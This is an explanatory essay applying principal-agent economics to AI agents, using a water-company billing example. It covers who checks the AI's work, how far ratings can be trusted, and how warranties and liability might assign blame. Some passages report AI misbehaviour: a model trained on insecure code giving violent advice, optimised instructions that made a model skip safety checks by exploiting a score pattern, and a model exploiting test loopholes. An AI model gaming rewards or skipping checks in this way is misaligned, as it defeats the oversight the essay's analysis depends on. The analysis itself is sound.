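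Other errors come from a disposition the agent acquired in training. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write programs with security holes. The model then also gave alarming advice on unrelated matters, such as suggesting that a user with marital problems hire an assassin. It had not been instructed to give such advice and gained nothing by doing so.

Malenfant shows that a habit of skipping checks can arise in a similar way when a model's instructions are rewritten, without training the model. An automatic process repeatedly revised the instructions of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score in the game. The model's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its use of the query fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The revised instructions relied on the fact that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed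 that pattern, the model succeeded in only 12.5% of games with the revised instructions, and when he reversed it, the model never succeeded. With its original instructions, which still led it to make queries, the model succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these games respectively.

An agent like this would seem excellent until the pattern it relied on changed. Because queries lowered the score, one could call the result moral hazard, but a bonus for good results would have rewarded the agent's reliance on the pattern. Malenfant instead changes what the process rewards. The process compares games that look identical to the agent but have different hidden dangers, so no guess based on appearances can succeed in all of them. It credits a query only if it improved the outcome. The resulting instructions kept the agents making queries even after the pattern changed.

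The water company can use the same idea when it chooses between AI agents. It could prepare two copies of the billing records that have the same summary but differ in one old account, so that only an agent that opens the account can get both right. If an agent tends to guess, the company can choose another or report the problem to the provider.

If the company runs the 200 comparisons itself, it doesn't need to know whether the AI agent made an error because it lost count, misread the request or picked up a bad habit in training, since the company isn't relying on the agent's report.

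## The incentives of the person who checks

A water company that reruns the 200 comparisons itself no longer depends on its AI agent's report, but it now depends on whoever looks at the results. Supervisors can neglect their work too, and economists have long asked who should supervise them. The best-known answer is in Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972).

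Their main example is two men who lift heavy cargo onto trucks together. Anyone can weigh the cargo, but the weight doesn't show how much each man contributed. Suppose each man who slacks saves effort worth $10 a day to him but reduces the pair's earnings by $16. If they share their earnings equally, a man who slacks loses only $8 in pay and comes out $2 ahead. The same is true for his partner, but if both slack, each ends up $6 worse off than if both had worked.

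Someone who watches the men can prevent this, but watching takes effort, and a monitor on a fixed wage may not bother. Alchian and Demsetz thought this explains why the monitor in a traditional firm is also its owner. The owner pays the men an agreed wage and keeps the rest, which economists call the residual claim. When he stops one man from slacking, he gains the full $16.

The monitor doesn't have to be the owner, though. The blog post *cheung on alchian and demsetz* (2015) retells the economist Steve Cheung's story about men who pulled boats up a fast stretch of the Yangtze. An American passenger saw an overseer whipping them and demanded that somebody stop him. The captain replied that the men owned the right to pull boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. The men had a reason to want good monitoring and could presumably tell whether they were getting it.

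The clerk who checks the water company's bills earns her salary whether the bills are right or wrong. The owners keep the profit, but they don't see her at work.

### Why slack checking is hard to notice

The AI agent's own errors rarely met all the conditions for moral hazard, but the clerk's job meets them all. She may want to go home on time, a careful recalculation takes effort, her approval looks the same whether or not she recalculates, and she responds to pay and the risk of dismissal. She may still check carefully, as many people do out of pride or concern for the customer, but the company can't easily tell whether she does.

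A better AI agent makes a checker's neglect harder to notice. Suppose the clerk approves ten jobs without reading them. If the agent gets 20% of jobs wrong, there is an 11% chance that all ten are right. If it gets 5% wrong, the chance is 60%, and she may approve work unread for weeks before anyone complains.

### When the worker gains and the employer loses

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself or give it to an AI system. If she uses the AI, she decides how much effort to spend checking the result, and she redoes the task herself if she finds an error.

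In their default example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A correct result is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution that employs her, while a failure costs them 6 and 12. The units are arbitrary. The institution also bears 30% of the cost of her effort. Checking effort runs from 0 to 1 and costs her that same amount, and

chance of catching an error = 1 – 1 / (1 + 2 × checking ability × effort).

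The table uses these values for a worker of medium efficiency, whose cost of doing the task by hand is 2.5. For example, her payoff from working by hand is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. These figures are illustrative calculations from the model's formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| Way of working | Correct results | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
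| AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checked with ability 0.3 | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| AI, checked with ability 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The worker saves 2.5 in effort by delegating without checking and loses only 1.4 through the lower success rate. The institution saves 0.75 and loses 2.6. The worker skips the check because she has less at stake than her employer, not because she is careless or misinformed. The model assumes that she knows exactly how often the AI fails.

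Whether she checks depends on how good she is at it. Below an ability of about 0.18, she doesn't check at all, because even the first bit of effort catches too few errors to be worth her while. Between 0.18 and about 0.37, she checks, but the institution would still be better off if she worked by hand. Above 0.37, both she and the institution gain from the AI.

A better AI system can make the institution worse off. For example, suppose a faster worker has a checking ability of 0.1, and doing the task by hand lowers her payoff by only 1. With the default AI, she works by hand, which gives her 3.5 and the institution 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, she switches to delegating without checking because that gives her 3.8, and the institution's payoff falls to 6.2. The institution recovers its loss only when the AI's success rate reaches about 74%.

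Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real work, using data on clinicians who read medical images. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 14 cases. This looks like the pattern the model predicts, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues offer the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

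### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each read 44 applications for a software job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew how good at maths each one was. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

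Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or almost perfect. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with it. The table shows his estimates for the last 32 applications, excluding the almost perfect AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% |
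| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

The difference in time is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The recruiters with the weaker AI didn't clearly open more sections of the applications, so they seem to have spent the extra ten seconds thinking about much the same information.

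The evidence on the quality of decisions is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance, and the difference in confidence-weighted accuracy is borderline statistically significant. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that better AI reduced effort, but not that it led to worse decisions. Ethan Mollick goes further in his book *Co-Intelligence*. In a passage quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), he writes that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's estimates they did slightly better, though that difference could also be chance.

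Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes get better results from a lower-quality AI because it keeps people attentive. But a recruiter who had copied the 85% AI every time would have been right about 85% of the time, well above either group in the table. The recruiters lost accuracy by overruling good advice, so in this task paying less attention would have helped. A checker is useful when she knows something the AI doesn't, and these recruiters had only a short application to go on. The water company's clerk may know that pensioners get one discount per household, so her inattention would do more harm.

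### Paying people to check

A rational checker will sometimes accept advice that she knows to be worse than her own judgment. According to Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, she accepts it if

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance – effort / (reward if right + penalty if wrong).

Suppose a checker earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would pay a penny to avoid the effort of thinking. She will then accept advice from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than she is.

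Holstein and colleagues tested three ways of paying 180 people to classify 30 distorted images with an AI's help. The first group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had solved the image themselves instead of accepting the AI's advice. The third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had solved the image themselves when the AI was unsure. Everyone could earn at most £1.80.

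The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the results. The flat bonus led people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. This is another case of multitask distortion, because the flat bonus rewarded independent work even on images where the AI was likely to be better.

A general bonus for accuracy did less in another experiment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters working without AI help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus didn't significantly improve accuracy with AI help either, and it didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI. The bonus may have been too small, or the raters may already have been doing their best.

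The model by Huang and colleagues gives another reason to prefer targeted rewards. Suppose the institution pays a bonus of 1 for every correct result to the worker whose checking ability is 0.3. Her success rate rises by less than one percentage point, and the institution's payoff falls from 6.3 to 5.7, because most of the bonuses are for results that would have been correct anyway. If the institution instead pays her 0.2 per unit of checking effort, its payoff rises to 6.6.

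That reward requires the institution to observe her effort. The water company could record how long the clerk keeps each bill open on her screen, but she could leave a bill open while she has lunch.

### Re-inspection, planted errors and penalties

Companies that hire contractors can inspect a random sample of the work and penalise faults, and the water company could do the same with its clerk's checks. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Dell'Acqua tested this, so applying it to people who check AI work is an inference. The figures in the water company example are invented.

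Suppose the AI agent gets 20% of jobs wrong. A careful check catches 80% of the errors but takes effort that the clerk values at $20, while skimming catches none. The careful clerk approves an error in 4% of jobs and the skimming clerk in 20%. If a colleague re-inspects one job in ten and finds every remaining error, skimming raises the chance that the colleague finds an error by 1.6 percentage points. The clerk would have to lose $1,250 for each discovered error to make skimming unattractive. If the agent improves and gets only 5% of jobs wrong, the penalty would have to be $5,000. Few employers could take that much from a clerk over one missed discount, and careful clerks would sometimes have to pay it too, because they miss some errors.

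The company can do better by looking for evidence that the clerk did the check. It could hide the AI agent's amount until she has entered her own calculation. A colleague who re-inspects one job in ten can then spot made-up calculations even when the agent's bill was right. If the colleague always spots these, a $200 penalty is enough, however good the agent becomes.

Planted errors also work regardless of how often the agent fails. If the company puts a known error into one job in ten and pays the clerk $250 for each one she finds, a careful clerk earns an average of $20 a job, just enough to cover her effort. The company also learns what share of errors she catches, which it needs to know to decide whether delegation is worthwhile. If she finds 40 of 50 planted errors, her true rate is probably between about 69% and 91%.

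The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the company plants only wrong sums, the clerk will learn to look for wrong sums and may miss a discount given to the wrong person. Someone also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

A harsher approach makes the checker answer for every failure, which comes close to giving her the residual claim. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. A middling worker who can't detect any errors would go back to working by hand only if her own stake rose to 25. If the institution raised her stake through penalties alone, her payoff from working by hand would fall from 2.0 to minus 0.75, and she would probably want higher base pay or another job.

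Penalties for missed errors also give a checker a reason to reject good work. The clerk could protect herself by sending back every unusual bill, unless the company also counts needless rejections against her.

### Tired, overloaded or unable to tell

Checkers also miss errors because they are tired, have too much to read, or can't recognise an error when they see it. Better incentives may do little about any of these.

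Huang and colleagues extend their model to a worker with limited time or attention. The worker with a checking ability of 1 would like to spend 0.68 units of effort. If she has time for only 0.3, she catches 38% of errors instead of 58%, and a bonus can't change that. She doesn't have time to do the task by hand either. A programmer who receives more changes in a week than she can review is in the same position.

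However, overload doesn't explain Dell'Acqua's main result. He assigned the AI systems at random and gave everyone the same number of applications, and the recruiters with the weaker AI spent ten more seconds on each one. The others could presumably have done so too. Accuracy also didn't fall in the second half of the task. But the task was planned to take about an hour, so it is weak evidence about a clerk who checks bills all week.

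Making errors easier to find may not make people's checking more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. One tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that people's own standards for a correct result can be subjective and can change as they work. For example, a clerk who isn't sure whether the discount applies to each pensioner or each household can't tell whether the bill is right, however closely they check it.

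Planted errors can help the company distinguish these causes. If the clerk finds 80% of them in the morning but only 50% late in the afternoon, shorter checking sessions will probably help more than a bonus. If her rate stays low all day but rises when the company offers a reward, that suggests she had been holding back effort. If she still misses most of them with a reward and plenty of time, she needs training, or the company needs a checker who knows the tariffs better.

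## Ratings and reputation

If a software firm has already served fifty utilities, a water company whose own staff can't tell good work from bad can ask how those customers fared instead of inspecting everything itself. Barzel's shoppers trusted a brand of peas for much the same reason. Banerjee and Duflo found signs that reputation affected the contracts of Indian software firms.

Reputation helps customers predict how well a seller will work, and it gives the seller something to lose. A freelancer's ratings usually do both, because the person who did the work also needs the next job. An AI agent's ratings can help customers predict its work, but only its provider can lose business from bad ratings.

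### What a seller loses by cheating

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one loses them all.

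Even this may not be enough if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work. The firm then earns nothing extra on future sales, so it has nothing to lose by forfeiting them and will cheat. Customers will expect this and pay only for the quality they can check before buying.

The price has to include a premium above the cost of good work, which Klein and Leffler liken to protection money. The firm stays honest if

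premium per period / discount rate ≥ one-time saving from cheating.

The left side is the present value of all the premiums the firm would lose, starting next period. Suppose an offshore firm can save $40 by skipping its tests once, and the discount rate is 10% per period. A premium of $4 a period is worth $4 / 0.10 = $40 today, just enough to offset the saving. At $3 a period, the lost premiums are worth only $30, so the firm gains $10 by cheating.

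The $4 depends on favourable assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time, using the same reasoning with invented figures.

| Situation | Premium needed per period |
|---|---|
| The firm expects to continue forever, and every customer hears of any cheating | $4 |
| The firm can sell twice as much while it cheats | About $9 |
| The firm has a one-in-five chance of closing after each period | $15 |
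| Customers discover only one in four cases of cheating | $16 |
| Everyone knows the firm's last period | No premium is enough |

The last row holds even if the firm has many periods left. Suppose it will close after three. In the third period it has no future sales to protect, so it will cheat, and customers who know this won't pay a premium then. The firm therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the second period, and by the same argument, in the first. Klein and Leffler point out that this happens only if customers know the closing date in advance. If they know only that the firm will close some day, a premium can still deter cheating.

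High premiums attract competitors, but a newcomer can't win customers by charging less, because customers would expect it to cheat at the lower price. Firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. The spending can reassure customers who don't know the firm's costs, since a firm that planned to cheat once and disappear would have little reason to spend so much.

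In AI, the condition applies to the provider. A provider that secretly runs the billing agent on a cheaper model saves money now but risks future sales. Klein and Leffler find that firms with growing demand need smaller premiums because they have more future business to lose, which should help customers of a growing provider. But customers struggle to detect a substituted model, and a provider with spare computing capacity can expand much faster than a firm that has to hire programmers. In the example, if a cheating seller could sell eleven times as much before customers found out, no premium would stop it from cheating.

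A provider that retires a model will still want to sell the next one, so the retirement date doesn't create the last-period problem by itself. The problem is more serious when the provider is a start-up that customers expect to close in June.

### Why most freelancers have five stars

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers report every disappointment, but real customers are often more lenient. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market in which employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

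The freelancers might have improved, so the researchers compared public ratings with private feedback on the same jobs. For a time, the platform asked employers for this private feedback and promised not to show it to freelancers or other employers. About 15% of employers privately said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Among those who privately answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more.

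Over nine months, average private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. Employers' comments also suggest that they lowered their standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Using a statistical model that predicts ratings from comments, Filippas and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the long-run increase in ratings came from lower standards. The true share may be higher if employers' comments also became more generous.

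In the platform's own surveys, some employers said they feared retaliation and others said they didn't want to harm the freelancer (Filippas et al., 2019 version). The platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so a freelancer couldn't retaliate with a bad rating but could still complain or refuse to help later.

A change in March 2015 helps separate these motives. The platform began to publish averages of the private ratings, updating each average only after five new ratings so that freelancers could rarely tell who had given which score. Private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation alone shouldn't have caused much of a rise, so it seems that many employers didn't want to damage someone's prospects.

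Kindness explains why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. According to Filippas and colleagues, they rise because each generous rating raises the standard for the next. Once most freelancers have five stars, four stars look like a warning. A four-star rating then harms a freelancer more than it used to, so fewer employers give one.

Good ratings are less informative when disappointed employers also give them. Suppose half of all freelancers are good and satisfy their employers 80% of the time, while the rest do so 20% of the time. If every employer rates honestly, a freelancer with a good rating has an 80% chance of being one of the good ones. If only one in five disappointed employers gives a bad rating, 90% of ratings are good, and the chance falls to 53%. A bad rating is still strong evidence, because satisfied employers in this example never give one.

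### Inflated scores without kindness

A clerk who gives a billing agent two stars doesn't have to worry that the agent will lose income. Filippas and colleagues expect less rating inflation when people rate products, and they cite research in which Amazon ratings became more negative over time. AI agents are probably closer to products in this respect. Customers may rate an agent more kindly if it comes from a small developer they know.

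Another reason an AI agent's score can be too high is that its provider can choose which benchmark results to publish. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, and its provider runs ten equally difficult tests of 200 problems each. By chance alone, the best result will be about 65% on average. If the provider advertises only that result, it reports the score accurately but overstates the agent's ability. A score can also be too high because the model exploited loopholes in the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

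A vendor that collects its own reviews can also ask only customers who renewed their contracts and leave out those who quit. Reviews can be faked too. Filippas and colleagues cite a study of Yelp which found that restaurants used fake reviews to promote themselves and harm competitors. The freelance platform made fraud harder by accepting ratings only after a completed job and giving more weight to ratings from expensive jobs. A marketplace for AI agents could do the same.

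None of these safeguards helps with faults that customers haven't noticed, because ratings only let customers share what their inspections found. If the billing module contains a security hole, fifty satisfied utilities may all have rated it before anyone found the hole.

### Newcomers without a first rating

Inexperienced workers have the opposite problem from inflated ratings, because nobody has rated them. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave them either detailed or coarse public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did getting the more detailed evaluation. Random selection matters because employers normally choose the most promising applicants, who might have done well anyway.

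Pallais's explanation is that an employer who tries out a newcomer produces information that mostly benefits others. Suppose the water company would gain $20 on a job by hiring an experienced freelancer. It would gain $50 with half of all newcomers and lose $30 with the other half, an average gain of $10, so it hires the experienced freelancer.

Yet trying the newcomer might be worthwhile for the market as a whole. In half of the trials, she would turn out to be worth $30 more than the experienced freelancer on every later job. If her rating is public, other employers will compete for her, and much of that gain will go to her as higher pay. She would gladly compensate the company for the $10 it gives up by trying her. Where newcomers can't do this, employers hire too few of them.

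AI providers can often pay for a first rating by offering free trials or commissioning independent tests, and a good result helps them sell to every later customer. A small developer may not be able to afford much of this, so Pallais's problem probably remains for agents from unknown firms.

The same reasoning helps explain why many utilities might each test the same AI agent on their tariffs. A utility that tests the agent bears the whole cost and has little reason to publish the results unless someone pays it. An industry association could split the cost among its members and give them all one detailed evaluation.

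### Cheap new names

A seller with a bad record may try to start again under a new name. Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating can't do this, but on the internet it often can. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) recounts the case of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy in an online support group. After the group found her out, she joined other groups and told new stories.

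Their model matches pairs of players at random. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. When players have to keep their names, the others can punish a cheat in the next round, so a player can earn more by being honest. A cheat who can change names freely avoids the punishment by returning under a new one.

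Established players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. A player who cheats and then changes names gains 1 extra point, but in the next round has to let an established player take advantage, and so loses 1 point instead of earning 1. These dues leave the player 2 points worse off in that round, which outweighs the gain from cheating unless the player is likely to leave before then. Honest newcomers face the same dues. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation in a large group.

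An entry fee would discourage name changes without mistreating newcomers, but it would exclude people who expect to gain little from taking part. Friedman and Resnick also propose a certificate that gives each person one name per community. The name wouldn't reveal who the person is, but a cheat couldn't exchange it for a new one.

A developer on a marketplace for AI agents could withdraw a badly rated agent and list it again under another name, perhaps within minutes. Customers might respond by giving new agents only small, easily checked jobs, which would be a form of dues. Limiting each agent to one name wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer can create any number of agents. The certificate would have to identify the developer or provider. Large providers often rename their models, but they are less likely to escape a bad record this way because they have spent heavily on their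 company names.

### One record for many copies

A freelancer can complete only so many jobs, so even an honest record leaves a lot of doubt about how reliable she is. If she made mistakes in 2 of 40 jobs, her true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Thousands of customers can use copies of the same AI agent at once, so its record can be much longer. If it made mistakes in 2,000 of 40,000 similar jobs, its true error rate is almost certainly close to 5%.

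That precision applies to the average job. An agent with an overall error rate of 5% might fail on half of mid-month moves, and a single score would hide this. A freelancer's ratings may also come from easier work than the water company's, but she can tell the company that she has never handled tariffs.

An update can change an agent without changing its name, which can make even a very large record of ratings obsolete. This is the reverse of the problem that arises when names are easy to replace and the same seller can return under a new one. Users who rated Claude Code in February 2026, for example, couldn't have known about the changes that made it worse in March and April.

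One solution is to give recent jobs more weight. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, use such a rule in a simulated labour market. Each job receives a score between 0 and 1, which adds that amount to the agent's successes and the remainder to its failures. Before adding a new job, the rule multiplies the old totals by a forgetting factor. The public rating is

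(successes + W × market average) / (successes + failures + W),

where W determines how strongly the market average counts. An agent without a record starts at that average.

In one of their set-ups, the forgetting factor is 0.85 and W is 1. Suppose the market average is 0.5 and an agent has long scored 0.9 on its jobs, which gives it a rating of 0.85. An update then lowers its scores to 0.5. Its rating falls to 0.65 after five jobs and 0.57 after ten, so customers who hire it during this period get a worse agent than its rating suggests.

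Discounting old jobs faster would warn them sooner, but the rating would rest on less evidence. With a factor of 0.85, the rating never reflects more than the equivalent of about seven jobs, too few to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. The starting rating is also a weakness if agents can easily register under new names, because any agent rated below the market average would gain by doing so.

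A popular AI agent needn't depend on such a short memory. Its provider or a marketplace could start a new record for each version, which might cover thousands of jobs within a day. This works for faults that customers notice quickly. But if a fault in the billing program usually takes six months to appear and the provider updates the agent every two months, customers will never have a complete record of the version they are using.

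### A simulated job market for AI agents

Chiu and colleagues built their market, AI-Work, to study how language models compete for jobs. In each of 100 rounds, an agent can either bid for work or train one of its skills. The platform chooses among bidders by reputation and price, giving somewhat more weight to reputation. In the basic version, agents earn a flat fee, so good work helps them only by improving their chances of winning later jobs.

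Eight language models competed with two agents that followed fixed rules. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15.0%, by bidding low. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average reputation of the eight but won only 10.9%, while GPT-5 won 14.2% with one of the lower reputations. A higher reputation therefore didn't guarantee a larger market share, even though the platform gave reputation more weight than price.

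When Chiu and colleagues kept the reputation system but made payment depend on the quality of each job, average client benefit on their scale rose from 0.31 to 0.66. Agents also trained more on average, though this effect varied with the details of the reputation system. When the platform revealed earlier winning prices, agents undercut each other and the average winning bid fell from 71% to 61% of the client's budget.

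In another experiment, Chiu and colleagues let agents that acted at random do many jobs at once, and measured how concentrated the work became. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same amount of work and approaches 1 if a single agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when all jobs required the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 skills with separate reputations. In a human market, newcomers get some work because the best freelancers are busy. A top-rated AI agent may never be too busy to take another job, which would make it even harder for a new agent to get its first rating.

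The simulation leaves out most of the problems with real ratings. In the main experiments, a job's quality depended on the agent's skill and on chance, so no agent could save effort by doing careless work. The platform scored every job itself, so no customer gave a generous rating. Chiu and colleagues call AI-Work a stylised testbed and don't offer its results as forecasts. The models in it are also old now.

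They suggest that if customers could verify everything perfectly at no cost, reputation would become unnecessary and agents would compete on price alone. On freelance platforms, recorded work sessions have already partly replaced reputation.

### In what sense an AI agent has a reputation

Zhang and colleagues define reputation as what clients believe about an agent's abilities given its history. People sometimes say that AI agents have no reputation, but Zhang and colleagues point out that, by this definition, language models already have one, based on benchmarks and word of mouth. It separates leading models from lagging ones and affects which models people use. They also warn that benchmark scores may be a poor guide to performance in real work.

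The claim is true in Klein and Leffler's sense, because an AI agent doesn't receive the premium on future sales and so can't lose it. The models in AI-Work took future jobs into account when they bid and trained, but they were playing a game with payoffs set by the researchers, as were the models in Malenfant's experiment.

The provider has future sales to lose, but customers may not know which company to blame. If a developer builds the billing agent on another company's model, a wrong bill could come from the model or from the developer's instructions. Klein and Leffler note that when customers can't tell which firm produced something, poor quality harms the whole industry's sales, so each firm has less reason to avoid it. A rating that names only the agent would similarly spread the blame between the developer and the model's provider.

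Marketplaces for AI agents could record who supplied what, but it is too early to say how well their ratings predict good work. Chiu and colleagues cite several job sites from 2026, including ClawGig, a self-described freelance marketplace for AI agents, and ClawTasks, a self-described marketplace for bounties between agents. The rating rule in AI-Work is a research design that Chiu and colleagues tested only in simulation.

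Before relying on such a registry, the water company should find out whether a rating applies to the current version of the agent, whether it names both the developer and the underlying model, and whether the reviewers were paying customers with similar work. It should also ask whether customers can lower a rating months later, when a hidden fault appears. A lower rating would warn the next utility, but refunding the households that had already paid the wrong bills would require a warranty or some form of liability.

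## Warranties, liability and insurance when the worker cannot be made to pay

A warranty compensates a customer who has already received faulty work. As Barzel argued, it also reduces the need for inspection, because most faults show up in use.

Suppose the water company buys modules that an AI agent wrote, and 5% have a fault that costs $400 to repair. Without a warranty, the company spends $100 checking each module and an average of $20 on repairs. If the provider promises to repair whatever fails in use, the company can skip the check and would pay up to $120 more per module, while the promise costs the provider only $20 per module. Barzel adds that defects in new cars don't necessarily show poor workmanship, because drivers may find them more cheaply than the factory can.

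A repair warranty is enough only if a fault does little harm before someone notices it, as when a module crashes on the first day. If a module overcharges 40,000 households, or has a security hole that the company may discover only when someone exploits it, the warranty would also have to cover the consequences.

### Whose fault was the wrong bill?

Barzel argued that warranties give buyers less reason to be careful and encourage them to claim for damage they caused themselves, which is why used cars are seldom sold with warranties.

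Both limits seem to apply to AI agents, though Barzel didn't consider agents. A company with full cover might write vague instructions or let the agent change live bills without a trial run. If the company asks for "$10 off for pensioners" and the agent takes $20 off for a couple who both draw pensions, the company will say that the agent misread a simple request, and the provider will say that the request was ambiguous. A log shows exactly what the company wrote and what the agent did, which is more than a used-car dealer usually knows about how a buyer drove. The two sides can still disagree about how a competent worker should have understood the request, because the log doesn't record that.

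The two sides could avoid some of these disputes by limiting the warranty to rules they agreed in advance. One such rule could be the acceptance test for mid-month moves, which requires the two tenants' bills to add up to one household's bill. If the agent billed the standing charge twice, it would break this rule however the company had worded its instructions, so the provider would have to pay. The company would bear the loss from the $20 discount, because the discount would break no agreed rule. The warranty could also require the company to run a set of old bills through any new program before using it.

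### Penalties for those who cannot pay

A warranty is worth no more than the firm behind it can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) examined parties that can cause more harm than they can pay for. A party with $30,000 in assets will treat liability of $100,000 the same as liability of $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a small developer with $30,000 sells a billing agent that could do $100,000 of harm. Careful testing takes effort worth $5,000 to the developer and cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 2%. Testing prevents $8,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But it saves the developer only 8% of $30,000, or $2,400, so the developer skips it.

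This assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays whenever its product causes harm. Testing is then worthwhile for the developer only if it has at least $62,500 in assets. Under a negligence rule, a developer that tests properly owes nothing, so testing removes the whole 10% risk of having to pay, and $50,000 in assets is enough. Shavell finds that, in general, the negligence rule reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

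The developer may also sell a product that nobody should sell. If it earns $4,000 from the sale and expects to pay only $3,000 in damages, it comes out ahead. Yet even if it tested carefully, the testing and the remaining harm would cost $7,000 in total.

Insurance doesn't necessarily help. Full cover would cost the careless developer $10,000 at a fair price, and $7,000 of that would cover harm it would never have to pay for, so it may sensibly stay uninsured. The law could require cover. If the insurer can see whether the developer tests, the premium drops to $2,000 for one that does, which makes testing worth its cost. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way and the developer doesn't test. Compulsory insurance can then even make things worse, since a developer with $80,000 would have tested to protect its own money, and full cover removes that reason.

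Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can easily verify, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may not be able to judge. An insurer of AI agents could similarly confirm that a developer ran an agreed set of tests, but it would struggle to tell how much thought went into choosing them.

A law could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. But Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep out some small firms that ought to take part. A $100,000 requirement would exclude the developer in the example even if it were willing to pay for the $2,000 of expected harm that remains after testing.

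An AI agent is the extreme case of a worker who cannot pay, because it owns nothing. Giving it money to lose wouldn't help unless the prospect of losing it changed how the agent behaved. Besides safety regulation and criminal penalties, Shavell discusses holding someone else liable, as the law often does with employers when their employees cause harm. He argues that this reduces risk to the degree that the other party has assets at stake and can control whoever causes the harm. For an AI agent, that party could be the provider, the firm that deploys the agent or the person who uses it.

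### What agency law can contribute

Kolt looks for ways to divide this liability in agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others, without claiming that those rules apply directly to AI agents. Some of them would backfire. For example, a principal is less likely to be liable for a representative who acts independently, so a firm could escape liability by supervising its AI agent less. Giving the agent something of its own to lose wouldn't solve the problem either. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

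Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The water company could have prevented the $20 discount by writing a clearer instruction, and the provider was better placed to prevent the double standing charge. The clerk might have caught either mistake, but she can't pay for 40,000 wrong bills, so her share should fall on her employer.

Sometimes no single party meets both criteria. A small developer that built the billing agent on a larger company's model may have been the one able to prevent a fault, but it has only $30,000. The larger company could pay, but it may know nothing about water tariffs. On Shavell's reasoning, making the larger company liable would reduce risk only if it can influence the developer, for instance by demanding test results before granting access to the model.

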